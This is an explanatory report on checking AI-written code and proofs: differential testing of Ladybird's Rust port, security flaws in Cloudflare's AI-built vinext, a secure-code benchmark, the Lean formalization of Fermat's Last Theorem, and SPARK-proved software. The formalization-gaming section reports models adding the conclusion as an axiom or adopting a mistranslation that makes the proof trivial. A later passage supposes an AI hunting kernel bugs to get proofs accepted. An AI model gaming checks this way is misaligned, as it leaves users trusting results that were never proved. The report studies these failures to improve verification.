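From the start, the Rust version had to produce the same output as the C++ version, byte for byte. It did so on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script they processed. According to Ladybird (2026), the Rust version is now on by default, but users can switch back to C++ or run both and compare them.

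### What a comparison catches

Differential comparison runs two programs on the same input and reports any difference. Nobody has to work out the right answer in advance, so any script on any website can serve as a test.

Ladybird's comparison was especially strict because it covered the tree and the bytecode as well as what scripts finally do. For example, JavaScript reads `a + b + c` as `(a + b) + c`. Suppose the translated parser grouped it as `a + (b + c)` instead. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 would still give 6, but 1, 2 and the text "3" would give "123" instead of "33". An ordinary test exposes this mistake only if its author thought of mixing numbers and text, while comparing the trees exposes it in any script that contains such an expression, whatever the values are.

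The C++ code is older than the translation, so the expected results are also independent of the AI. But the comparison checks only the output, and only for the inputs that someone runs. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) had coding agents extend a program that predicts how a computer network will route its traffic. They compared its predictions with results from trusted simulated or emulated routers. After the program passed the initial cases, a second agent read the new code and invented harder cases, and in most runs some of these exposed further errors. Two of the finished versions gave the same answers at very different speeds. On a network of 18 routers, one answered a question in 0.16 seconds and the other had no answer after 20 minutes. Ladybird measured speed separately and found no slowdown.

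A comparison can also pass because it never compared anything. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), an AI agent discovered that one of its own comparison loops had used the wrong file names and so had compared no files. A simple safeguard is to introduce a difference on purpose and see whether the comparison reports it. Comparison was still worthwhile in that project, where differential testing, independent review and mutation testing exposed several pieces of faulty work that had passed the agents' own checks.

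### Copying the original's mistakes

If the old parser accepts an invalid script, a new parser that rejects it fails the comparison, so the AI has to reproduce the bug. Kling accepted this, putting compatibility with the C++ version first and correctness "a close second". The Rust code also assigns temporary storage the same way the C++ code does, because a different assignment would change the bytecode.

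The test262 suite offers some protection because it is based on the JavaScript standard, not on Ladybird's code. But Kling's report of zero regressions means only that no test got worse, so a test that failed because of an old bug could still be failing.

Protogeros and colleagues saw agents copy router software's deviation from a published standard. For one routing feature, the agents first ranked routes in the order the standard prescribes. The router software uses a different order, so the comparison failed, and the agents changed their program to match the software. This was right for a program that predicts what real routers do, but it would be a mistake in a rewrite meant to follow the standard.

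### A security hole in the old code

In April 2026, the security company Calif reported that Claude had found, within a few hours, a way to take over Ladybird and had written a working attack. Calif's *MAD Bugs* traces the problem to the code that connects JavaScript to WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. Ladybird's engine kept a pointer to a block of memory that a web page can enlarge. After the page enlarged the block twice, the pointer still led to memory the engine had released.

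This code was still in C++, so the AI translation did not introduce the fault. Another researcher had reported the same bug a few days earlier, but the first fix covered only the first enlargement. One vulnerability elsewhere in the browser is weak evidence that the translated code is safe. It does show that the translation could do little for the browser's overall security while the most exposed parts remained in C++.

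### Cloudflare's rewrite of Next.js

Vercel makes Next.js and competes with Cloudflare in hosting websites. Next.js is hard to run on other companies' platforms, so Cloudflare built vinext, a separate program that offers developers the same functions. Faulkner describes in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* how one engineering manager directed the AI for less than a week, at a cost of about $1,100. The AI wrote almost every line.

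For each task, the AI wrote both the code and its tests. If the tests passed, the code was merged, and if they failed, the AI got the error messages and tried again. The project ended with more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 tests that operate a real browser, and some of the tests came from Next.js. The project also used a type checker, and AI agents reviewed the pull requests. Faulkner still had to correct the AI regularly, because some changes looked right but did not match what Next.js does.

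Vercel's chief executive, posting on X as @rauchg, soon announced that the company had confirmed seven vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports a separate search, in which the security firm's AI scanner produced 45 findings overnight and the firm confirmed 24 by hand. Of those, it rated four as critical, seven as high, eight as medium and five as low or informational.

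The two lists overlap, and many of Hacktron's findings share a cause, so there were fewer than 31 separate faults. Both companies also stood to gain, since Vercel is a competitor and Hacktron sells the scanner. But Hacktron published demonstrations of the main flaws, so their existence is hard to dispute. The severity ratings are less certain, and Hacktron warns that its model often gets them wrong.

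### How one user could see another's data

One of the flaws concerns caching. A cache saves the answer to a request so that the next identical request is faster. To decide which requests are identical, vinext looked at the web address, the type of request and any data sent with it. It ignored the part that identifies the user. If two people requested their own profiles from the same address, the cache treated the requests as identical:

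| Request | Right answer | vinext's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First user requests a profile | first user's profile | first user's profile |
| First user requests it again | saved copy | saved copy |
| Second user requests the same address | second user's profile | first user's profile |

A developer checking whether the cache works will naturally test the first two rows, and vinext passes both. Next.js avoids the problem in the third row by keeping requests with login details out of the shared cache. Hacktron did not find this rule in the Next.js documentation or tests, so copying both exactly would not have reproduced it.

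Another flaw could mix up users' data when their requests overlapped, but the tests sent only one request at a time. In a third case, vinext decoded web addresses twice and ran the login check in between. The check did not recognize the half-decoded address of a protected page, so it let the visitor through. Each part worked correctly on its own, and the fault appeared only when they ran together.

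A functional test checks that a particular request gets the right answer. A security requirement is broader. In this case, no request, from anyone and in any order, may return another user's private data. Thousands more tests with a single user would not have exposed the cache flaw, although one test with two users would have.

PentesterLab (2026) recommends studying every known vulnerability in the original program and turning each one into a test for the rewrite. These tests cover only published faults. The company also suggests comparing the two programs' code and checking whether each difference affects security, which takes longer but could reveal an undocumented rule.

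Differential comparison could also have found the cache flaw, even if nobody knew the rule. If Cloudflare had sent all three requests to both programs, the third answer would have differed. But somebody would still have had to include a second user. Cloudflare would also have had to choose which parts of each answer should match, because vinext deliberately builds pages differently and sends much smaller files to the browser.

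Copying Next.js exactly would not have made vinext secure either. In May 2026, Vercel and the team behind React, the library Next.js is built on, disclosed several vulnerabilities in React and Next.js. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several, including ways to bypass the checks that run before a page loads and ways to plant false content in a cache.

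The problem is not unique to AI. PentesterLab cites `url-parse`, a small package meant as a lighter alternative to established programs for reading web addresses. Researchers found six vulnerabilities in it in under two years. In Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, an analyst who interviewed the leaders of the vinext project says he long advised clients against big rewrites because they throw away years of hidden fixes. AI makes such rewrites much cheaper, and a new program can now reach customers within days, before anyone has tried to attack it.

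### Cloudflare's warnings and response

In its announcement, Cloudflare called vinext experimental and warned that it was less than a week old, had not handled much real traffic and should be used cautiously in production. Cloudflare also listed missing features and said that vinext covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers. But it also called vinext a "drop-in replacement" and said customers were already using it, including a team running a test version of the American government site CIO.gov. A customer might reasonably have concluded that the main risk was a missing feature.

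Hacktron reports that Cloudflare began to fix the flaws after Vercel's report. The problems Hacktron had reported were also fixed, although the firm says it never received an acknowledgement.

### How often working code is secure

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured the gap between working code and secure code. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the faulty code from each project, and had six AI agents rewrite it. The agents were given a description of what the code should do, which never mentioned security. Each vulnerability yielded three tasks: writing a function, one or more whole files, and a larger part of the project.

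Hidden tests checked whether the resulting program worked, and separate tests attacked it while it was running. The researchers did not want to judge security by the code's text, because some of the original tests would accept a program just for containing certain comments. Automatic scanners can also misjudge code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a scanner found the expected weakness in 18% of a set of AI-written programs, while people who read the programs found it in 74%.

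The agents produced working code on 73.6–91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. For four of the others, the researchers repeated the experiment with one added sentence asking for secure code:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
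| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Without the reminder, about three-quarters of these models' working programs were vulnerable. With the one-sentence reminder, the share for GPT-5.6-Sol fell to 47%. That is a large improvement, but the share is still far too high to put the code online unreviewed.

These figures don't apply to ordinary programming. Every task came from code with a known vulnerability, and the researchers favoured difficult cases. They also accepted a set of functional tests only if both the vulnerable original and its repaired version passed, so the tests could not detect the vulnerability. The study measures how often agents avoid a vulnerability that nobody has warned them about. Newer models than the six tested are already available.

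The agents avoided some security flaws much more often than others. Their code was working and secure on 34% of the tasks about memory errors, which careful programmers guard against out of habit. That fell to 2.4% when the program had to refuse to contact certain internal addresses, and 0.7% when it had to withhold private information. The reminder barely helped with these last two. An agent can't tell from a functional description which data a website should keep secret, so it is debatable whether the agent or the description is at fault. A user who only checks that the program works will not notice the flaw in either case.

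In one task, Kimi-K3 rewrote the part of a program that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a bug with damaged files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because its code read the files with a setting that lets an uploaded file create objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the safe setting.

Experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. A rewrite can therefore contain the original's flaws even when nobody compares the two. The agents' code was both working and secure at least as often when they rewrote a larger part of the project as when they filled in single functions, perhaps because a single function has to fit into code designed around the vulnerable version.

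The models also failed on different tasks. At least one of the six wrote working, secure code for 44% of the tasks, so having a second model review the code could help.

### Three conditions for easier checking

Krentsel and co-authors expect software to be easier to verify if an authoritative artifact, such as a standard, fixes what it should do, if it has a bounded, formal interface, and if an existing implementation can serve as a reference. The two rewrites compare as follows:

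| Condition | Ladybird's front end | vinext |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative artifact | JavaScript standard and the C++ code | documentation and tests, which omit some security rules |
| Bounded, formal interface | script in, bytecode out | web requests from many users, with caches and changing data |
| Existing implementation | ran on every tested input | mainly a source of tests and information |

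The two projects differ most clearly in their interfaces. Ladybird's front end takes a script and returns bytecode, and neither the user's identity nor the previous script should affect the result. The correct response from vinext can depend on who is asking, what the cache contains, which other requests are in progress, and which platform hosts it. One of the worst flaws affected every request on Cloudflare's own platform, because a feature that vinext used to isolate users from one another was not available there.

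vinext might seem to meet the other two conditions. Faulkner credits its success to a well-documented target, a large test suite, a good build tool to start from and a capable model. These explain how the AI could write so much working code in a week. But the documentation left out the cache rule, and Cloudflare had a complete reference implementation without systematically comparing results against it. For security, the authoritative artifact was really the Next.js code, with all its undocumented rules.

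In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, the researchers gave agents the manuals for standard utility programs but did not let them run the installed versions. They counted an agent's program as correct if it did what the manual described, even if its output was not identical to the original's.

Larger projects have also benefited from having an existing program to check against. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on a port of about a million lines, apparently of the JavaScript tool Bun. AI wrote and refined the port over a couple of months, and it now runs on millions of developers' machines. Dix says that having the old program to compare against didn't make this easy, because someone still had to build the checking system.

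A model may have memorized the program it is asked to rewrite. Epoch AI raises this concern about MirrorCode, its benchmark in which AI reimplements open-source programs, although it doubts that memorization explains most of the results. Memorization matters much less for checking a rewrite than for measuring a model's ability, because matching output is just as useful whether the model remembered the code or worked it out.

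Ladybird's check will become weaker as the project improves the code. Kling wants to simplify the Rust version once the project can retire the C++ one. The simplified code may produce different bytecode, which a byte-for-byte comparison would reject. The project could instead compare what scripts do, but then a mistake like the wrong grouping in `a + b + c` can go unnoticed until a script mixes numbers and text.

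## Mathematical proofs written by AI and checked by Lean

A mathematical proof covers every case, unlike a comparison on chosen inputs. AI systems now write proofs in the proof assistant Lean that are far too long for anyone to read, so people who rely on these proofs need to know what Lean checks and what they still have to read themselves.

### How Lean checks a proof

This short theorem in Lean says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

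```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  exact ha.add hb
```

The first line is the statement that if two natural numbers (whole numbers from 0 up) are both even, then their sum is even. The second line is the proof, which applies a fact from Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is a kind of type checking. Lean turns the second line into a proof term, which records the whole argument in Lean's basic logic. The kernel then checks that this term has the type given by the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with only what is needed to construct and check expressions in that logic.

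Longer proofs use tactics, commands that search for steps or do routine algebra. A tactic can have bugs, but it only produces a term, which the kernel then checks. According to Lean's own description, these bugs therefore don't make the system unsound. The same reasoning applies to an AI that writes proofs, however often it guesses wrong.

A proof can also rely on definitions and axioms. For example, Mathlib defines `Even a` to mean that *a* = *r* + *r* for some *r*. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof treat related objects as equal, and the third lets it pick an element from any non-empty collection. Authors can write `sorry` where a proof is missing. Lean records each gap as an extra axiom, so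 a command that lists a theorem's axioms will reveal a gap even if it is in another file.

To rely on the example, a reader has to understand the first line, look up `Even` and check the list of axioms. The reader could ignore the second line even if it were much longer.

### Thirteen million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. He had presented an earlier version in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to close. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete formalization, a translation of the proof into a language that a computer can check.

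Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in eleven days. The proof has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, plus some 533,000 smaller lemmas. People occasionally told the agents what to work on first, but people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem. Reading the proof at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days.

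The agents worked on a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prove2Me*. The platform splits a large proof into separate theorems and checks each one on the assumption that the theorems it depends on are true, so a "proved" mark there does not mean that the whole proof has been checked. Anthropic's team recompiled the whole proof outside the platform and then built it as a single project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The build also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version.

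Two outside tools confirmed the result. Comparator checked that the proved statement matches a reference file that uses only Mathlib, then ran the entire proof through the kernel again. Nanoda, a separately written kernel that Anthropic modified slightly for speed, accepted every declaration.

The agents made many mistakes. On the last day, one of them approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it, and another found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but the kernel would not have accepted a proof. Odd definitions could not harm the final result either, because the theorem's statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. It means the same thing however the agents defined the advanced objects they used to prove it.

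This protection doesn't extend to the intermediate results. The files contain theorems named after Wiles, Mazur and Ribet, but these cover only the special cases that the argument needs. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. Anyone who wants to reuse one has to read its statement and the definitions it uses.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, looked for signs of cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the code and had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it found, which defined a convenience tactic, and concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

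Buzzard had already put the chance that Wiles's proof was right at 99.9%, so the formalization adds little confidence in Fermat's theorem. For the same reason, it is a weak test of whether Lean would reject an AI's "proof" of a false statement. The formalization does show that people can check an enormous AI proof without reading it.

The code is also hard to maintain. A clean build takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine, and when the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file. These faults don't affect whether the theorem is true, but they would keep the proof out of Mathlib, just as similar faults led maintainers to reject working bug fixes.

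### A correct proof of an easier problem

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, many of them still open. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved number 124 on a website that collects them. Lean accepted the proof, but the problem turned out to have two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The reciprocals of the bases minus 1 must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

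In the easy version, the powers include *d*⁰ = 1 for every base *d*. For 3, 4 and 7, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Let *x* be any number on this list after the opening 1s. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of *d* smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Over all the bases, these sums total at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) total at least 1. So no number on the list exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. By Brown's criterion, a list that starts with 1 and has this property can produce every positive whole number, which completes the proof.

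The harder version leaves out the smallest powers, including the 1s. Without them, powers of 3, 4 and 7 cannot make 15, for example, and the short argument no longer works. A proof would have to show that such gaps eventually stop.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explains that the original 1996 paper asked the harder question. The easier one appeared in two problem collections from 1997, and Bloom speculates that Erdős may have written it down wrong. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Boris Alexeev of Harmonic believed that the Lean statement accurately represented the one on the website. If he was right, an accurate translation into Lean could not have prevented the misunderstanding,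 because the website's text already differed from the original question.

Bloom posted this explanation about three hours after the discussion began. That was possible because mathematicians knew the problem and could look up the original paper. A question that an AI or a single researcher has just invented is not yet known to other mathematicians and has no earlier paper to consult.

### How often formal statements are unfaithful

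A formal statement is unfaithful if it doesn't mean the same thing as its source. Most evidence on how often statements are unfaithful comes from benchmarks, which are collections of problems that people have translated into Lean to test AI systems.

*Ground False* reports an audit of 367 statements from one such collection, ProofNet. Of these, 204 (56%) were unfaithful, including 104 that were false. In six other benchmarks, the unfaithful share ranged from 4.8% to 60%, so the share depends heavily on how carefully people prepared the collection.

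The false statements can waste an AI's time, but they can't lead to a false acceptance, because Lean won't accept a proof of them. The other 100 are more dangerous because an AI may prove one, and the user may then believe the original problem is solved. Some of them may be stronger than the original, and a proof of one of those would still settle it.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a search for faults in about 10,000 problems from five widely used Lean benchmarks. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most were only warnings, but 398 were certain, for example because a computer found a counterexample or showed that nothing can satisfy a theorem's assumptions. The checkers can't recognize every difference in meaning, so the number of faulty problems is probably higher than 398.

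Some faults come from Lean's arithmetic. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 because no natural number is negative. The familiar rule (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is then false, since (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5 rather than 3. The same convention can make a task trivial, such as proving that *a* − *b* is never negative, which is true in Lean for any two natural numbers. Correcting such faults can therefore raise or lower an AI's score.

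*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) tested the full path from a problem in ordinary language to a proof, using the 488 competition problems in miniF2F. The success rate was about 36%. Earlier papers had reported that models could translate 97% of the problems correctly and that other models could prove 69% of the existing formal statements, which together suggest a rate of about 67%.

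The 97% came from an AI judge. When people reviewed the same model's translations for half of the problems, they accepted 62.7%, while the judge had accepted 97.5%. The benchmark was also faulty. More than half of its problems had a mismatch between the ordinary and the formal statement, often because the formal one was easier. Here are the results for two proving models on the same half, before and after the researchers corrected the benchmark:

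| Proving model | Benchmark | Problems with a proof that Lean accepted | Problems with a proof that also matched the original | Accepted proofs that did not match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | original | 60.2% | 35.2% | 42% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | corrected | 62.3% | 58.6% | 6% |
| Goedel-V2-7B | original | 77.5% | 49.2% | 37% |
| Goedel-V2-7B | corrected | 74.2% | 69.7% | 6% |

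The last column is the share of accepted output that is wrong. This share was about 40% even though the kernel made no mistakes. Correcting the problem statements lowered it to 6%, while using a better proving model made much less difference. These are small models from 2025, so current systems would prove more of the problems. Chen and colleagues cite another audit, in which only about 43% of the statements that an AI had proved were faithful.

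### Whether models bend statements to make proofs easier

An AI that writes both the statement and the proof could make the proof easier by changing the statement. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models do this with 303 logic puzzles in English, each with several premises and a conclusion. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate each puzzle into Lean and then prove the conclusion, disprove it or report that they could do neither.

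In one experiment, the models wrote the translation and the proof together. The researchers asked them to prove the conclusion in one run and its opposite in another. If the translation is faithful, at most one of these proofs can succeed, unless the premises contradict each other. The models usually admitted failure when they couldn't produce the requested proof, and the researchers found no systematic gaming. Both proofs succeeded for 3 to 11 problems per model and puzzle set, and many of those cases came from faulty puzzles. When the researchers hinted in the instructions that a literal translation might not be enough, the unfaithful share of the wrong answers rose from 16% to 35%, but that was only 17 cases.

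The models behaved differently when one request fixed the translation and a second asked for the proof. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. The researchers classified 105 of these, and in 59 the added axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. A simple comparison of the translation before and after the proof request exposes this kind of change.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises. In one puzzle, a premise described where something took place, and the conclusion was about a particular event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that reading the premise as a statement about the event would make the theorem trivial, and then used that reading. Its translation and proof agreed with each other, so comparing them did not expose the mistranslation. GPT-5 kept the distinction, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom,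 but still gave "uncertain" as its final answer.

These puzzles give a model unusual freedom because it has to define every term itself. The researchers also used an AI judge to classify most of the errors, and it missed at least one, in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The experiment didn't reward either model for a successful proof, so the results are weak evidence about models trained with rewards for proofs that Lean accepts.

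### Settled statements and new definitions

Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the ideal case for this kind of check. Mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries, and Mathlib already contained a statement of it that the AI had no part in writing. That statement is short and uses only basic arithmetic. Many thousands of other proofs use the same arithmetic, so an error in Lean's definition of addition, for example, would soon have been found.

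A theorem about a new concept has none of these advantages. For example, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, a certain kind of cubic equation, are always equal. Buzzard pointed out in the discussion of problem 124 that Mathlib had a definition of elliptic curves but not of either quantity. Suppose an AI wrote both definitions, and a mistake made both quantities always equal 0. The conjecture would then have a one-line proof with no unusual axioms, and every kernel would accept it. Comparator would help only if somebody had already written the right definitions in the reference file.

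One way to catch errors in a new definition is to prove known facts about it. If mathematicians have calculated that one of the quantities is 1 for a certain curve, a definition that always gives 0 will fail this check. Like a test suite, these checks can miss errors. The specification of an AI-written program has the same problem, because it usually contains definitions written only for that program.

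Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reports that researchers in recent papers on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, use Lean to claim credit for a theorem before they have written a readable proof. Until the readable proof appears, other mathematicians have to judge the result from its formal statement and definitions.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends that Lean check the proof and people check the statement being proved. Prove2Me follows this approach for its larger projects. A person must approve the main theorem, the definitions it uses and a few milestone theorems, but agents can add any number of other lemmas without human review. For people who can't read Lean, a separate AI agent that sees only the formal statement translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the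 translation with the source.

This agent pointed out that the formal version of a statement from another Erdős problem did not require two sets of numbers to be related, and that it also covered the case *n* = 0. A reader could easily miss both details in the code. However, the judge that accepted 97.5% of the translations in Ospanov and colleagues' study also translated them back, and an AI made the comparison. Prove2Me leaves the comparison to a person, which should help, but the person still depends on the agent to describe the code correctly.

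Some users avoid the problem by writing the main statement themselves. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes it with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors are accidental rather than the result of an AI's manipulation.

### Bugs in Lean and the use of several kernels

Even with the right statement, the result depends on a trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the verdict to hold and that the check does not itself examine. For Lean, this includes the logic, the kernel and the computer that runs it. The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks when the author of a proof may be trying to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI proofs in that category. Each check in this table covers more than the one above it:

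| Check | Additional protection |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted this proof, assuming that the imported files are sound |
| List of axioms | Exposes missing proofs and extra axioms, including those in imported files |
| lean4checker | Runs stored proofs through the kernel again, to catch theorems that bypassed it |
| Comparator | Compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted file, isolates the build and can use several kernels |

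The blue check marks are not enough to establish that a proof is correct. In 2026, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a false proof, a few lines long, that received them. The proof exploited a mismatch between two ways of evaluating an expression in Lean. One follows the expression's definition step by step. The other, native evaluation, runs compiled code, which is faster, but the kernel accepts the result without checking it.

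The two methods disagreed about a function that extracts part of a text. For one byte at an extremely high position, the function should return an empty text. Its definition gave that result, but the compiled version returned the entire original text. Lean could therefore prove both that the extracted part was empty and that it wasn't, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

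The kernel was not at fault. The trick was also visible in the list of axioms, because native evaluation had added a fourth axiom with `native_decide` in its name. Anthropic's proof could not have used this trick, since the project's build allows only the three standard axioms. Mathlib also bans native evaluation, as a user notes in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean's users. Lean's developers fixed the more urgent part of the bug about three hours after the report and the rest within five days. Such faults in compiled code can matter to people who run programs written in Lean, even if no proof depends on them.

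Kernels can have bugs too. Lean's kernel has built-in operations on whole numbers to speed up calculations. In another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, the Lean expert Mario Carneiro says that adding more of these operations had introduced two soundness bugs by May 2025, which are bugs that can let the kernel accept a proof of something false. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 74 resolved and 9 open reports of proofs of a contradiction in Agda, another proof assistant.

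A second kernel helps because a false proof then has to get past both programs. Lean now has several: the official kernel, nanoda (written in Rust), the partly verified lean4lean, and two kernels whose developers have proved them correct. An accidental error is unlikely to get past all of them. But separately written programs can share mistakes, as the students' missile programs did, and one of the remaining assumptions listed in the Lean Language Reference is that no bug is common to every kernel. An AI that is rewarded for accepted proofs might also search for such a bug. According to The Next Web, Buzzard reports that OpenAI's models reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness bugs in the version used for the Fermat proof.

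## Security software written by AI agents and proved in SPARK

A Lean proof is an example of checking by construction, in which the producer delivers evidence with the product and a simpler program checks that evidence. If the checker is sound, the user doesn't have to trust the producer. This method is older than AI coding agents and also works for ordinary software. In 2026, Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet described how AI agents had used this method to write cryptography and network protocols.

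### Programs that carry their own evidence

In the 1990s, researchers looked for a way to let applications run their own code inside the core of an operating system, where one faulty program can crash the whole computer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the operating system publish a safety policy and that each program come with a formal proof that it obeys it. They called this proof-carrying code.

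Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* demonstrates the method on a short machine-level function that adds up the numbers in a list. The recipient computes a logical formula from the function's code. If the formula is true, the code is safe. The producer supplies a proof of the formula, and a small program checks it. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still passes, the altered code is also safe. The recipient has to trust only the safety policy and the checker.

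The policy in this example requires the function to read only permitted memory and to return a whole number. A function that always returned 0 would also meet this policy, so the proof shows that the code is safe to run but not that it adds correctly.

Certifying algorithms apply the same idea to individual answers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return each answer with a certificate, a short proof that the answer is right. Suppose a program has to decide whether a host can seat guests at two tables so that nobody sits with an enemy. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the seating plan. If the answer is no, it is a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, but with an odd number, the last guest would share a table with the first, who is an enemy.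 The host can check either certificate without knowing how the program found it. Unlike the checks that Blum and Kannan developed, which work on a program's ordinary output, this approach requires the program to produce a certificate as well.

The developers of LEDA, a library of graph algorithms, adopted certificates around 1995. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) recounts that an early version had wrongly reported that some networks could not be drawn without crossing lines. The developers thought their checkers were so simple that anyone could see they were correct. Years later, an attempt at a formal proof revealed a gap in one of them. This checker examined the output of a program that pairs up as many connected points in a network as possible, but it never tested whether the two points in each pair were connected.

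The researchers also considered proving the pairing program itself, which had only 330 lines, but dropped the idea because they expected it to take several person-years. Proofs about programs have been rare because they take so much work, and AI agents may reduce that work.

### What GNATprove can prove

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write encryption routines, network protocols and a chat client in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. SPARK programs can include contracts, such as preconditions, which state what must be true when a routine starts, and postconditions, which state what must be true when it ends. The tool GNATprove turns the contracts, and every operation that could fail, into proof obligations. For example, if a routine reads item *i* of a list, GNATprove has to prove that the list always has an item *i*. It passes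 most obligations to automatic solvers.

GNATprove can establish that no permitted input will cause a run-time error in a program, such as reading outside a list or computing a number too large to store. But an encryption routine that returned the message unencrypted could also pass this check.

Proving functional correctness means proving that a routine computes the right result, so someone has to specify that result. In SPARK, the specification is often a ghost model, a simpler definition of the same function that exists only for the proof. GNATprove must then prove that the real code always agrees with the model.

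GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations in the collection, but for most components they covered only run-time errors:

| Component | Property proved | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 (digital fingerprints) | functional correctness | published test vectors |
| AES (encryption) | functional correctness | published test vectors, timing |
| X25519 (key agreement) | functional correctness | published test vectors, timing |
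| Ed25519 (signatures) | no run-time errors | published test vectors, timing |
| ML-KEM and FrodoKEM (quantum-resistant key exchange) | no run-time errors | published test vectors, timing |
| ML-DSA, XMSS and LMS (quantum-resistant signatures) | no run-time errors | published test vectors; reference programs for XMSS and LMS |
| TLS 1.3 (secure web connections) and Matrix chat client | no run-time errors | published test vectors, OpenSSL, matrix.org |
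| SSH (remote login) | no run-time errors | OpenSSH |
| IKEv2 (private networks) | no run-time errors | strongSwan |
| Certificate authority | functional correctness for reading data formats, otherwise no run-time errors | tests, including use with TLS |
| Hash map (stores values under keys) | functional correctness | tests |

The components with functional proofs are the ones whose mathematics is simple enough to model. None of the network protocols has a proof that it follows its standard or protects secret data. The hash map is an exception among the components because people wrote its code and contracts.

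The number of obligations is therefore a poor measure of how much the proofs cover. The hash map has nearly nine times as many obligations per line as the SSH program, probably because its proof also covers what the code computes.

### The loop and its layers of checks

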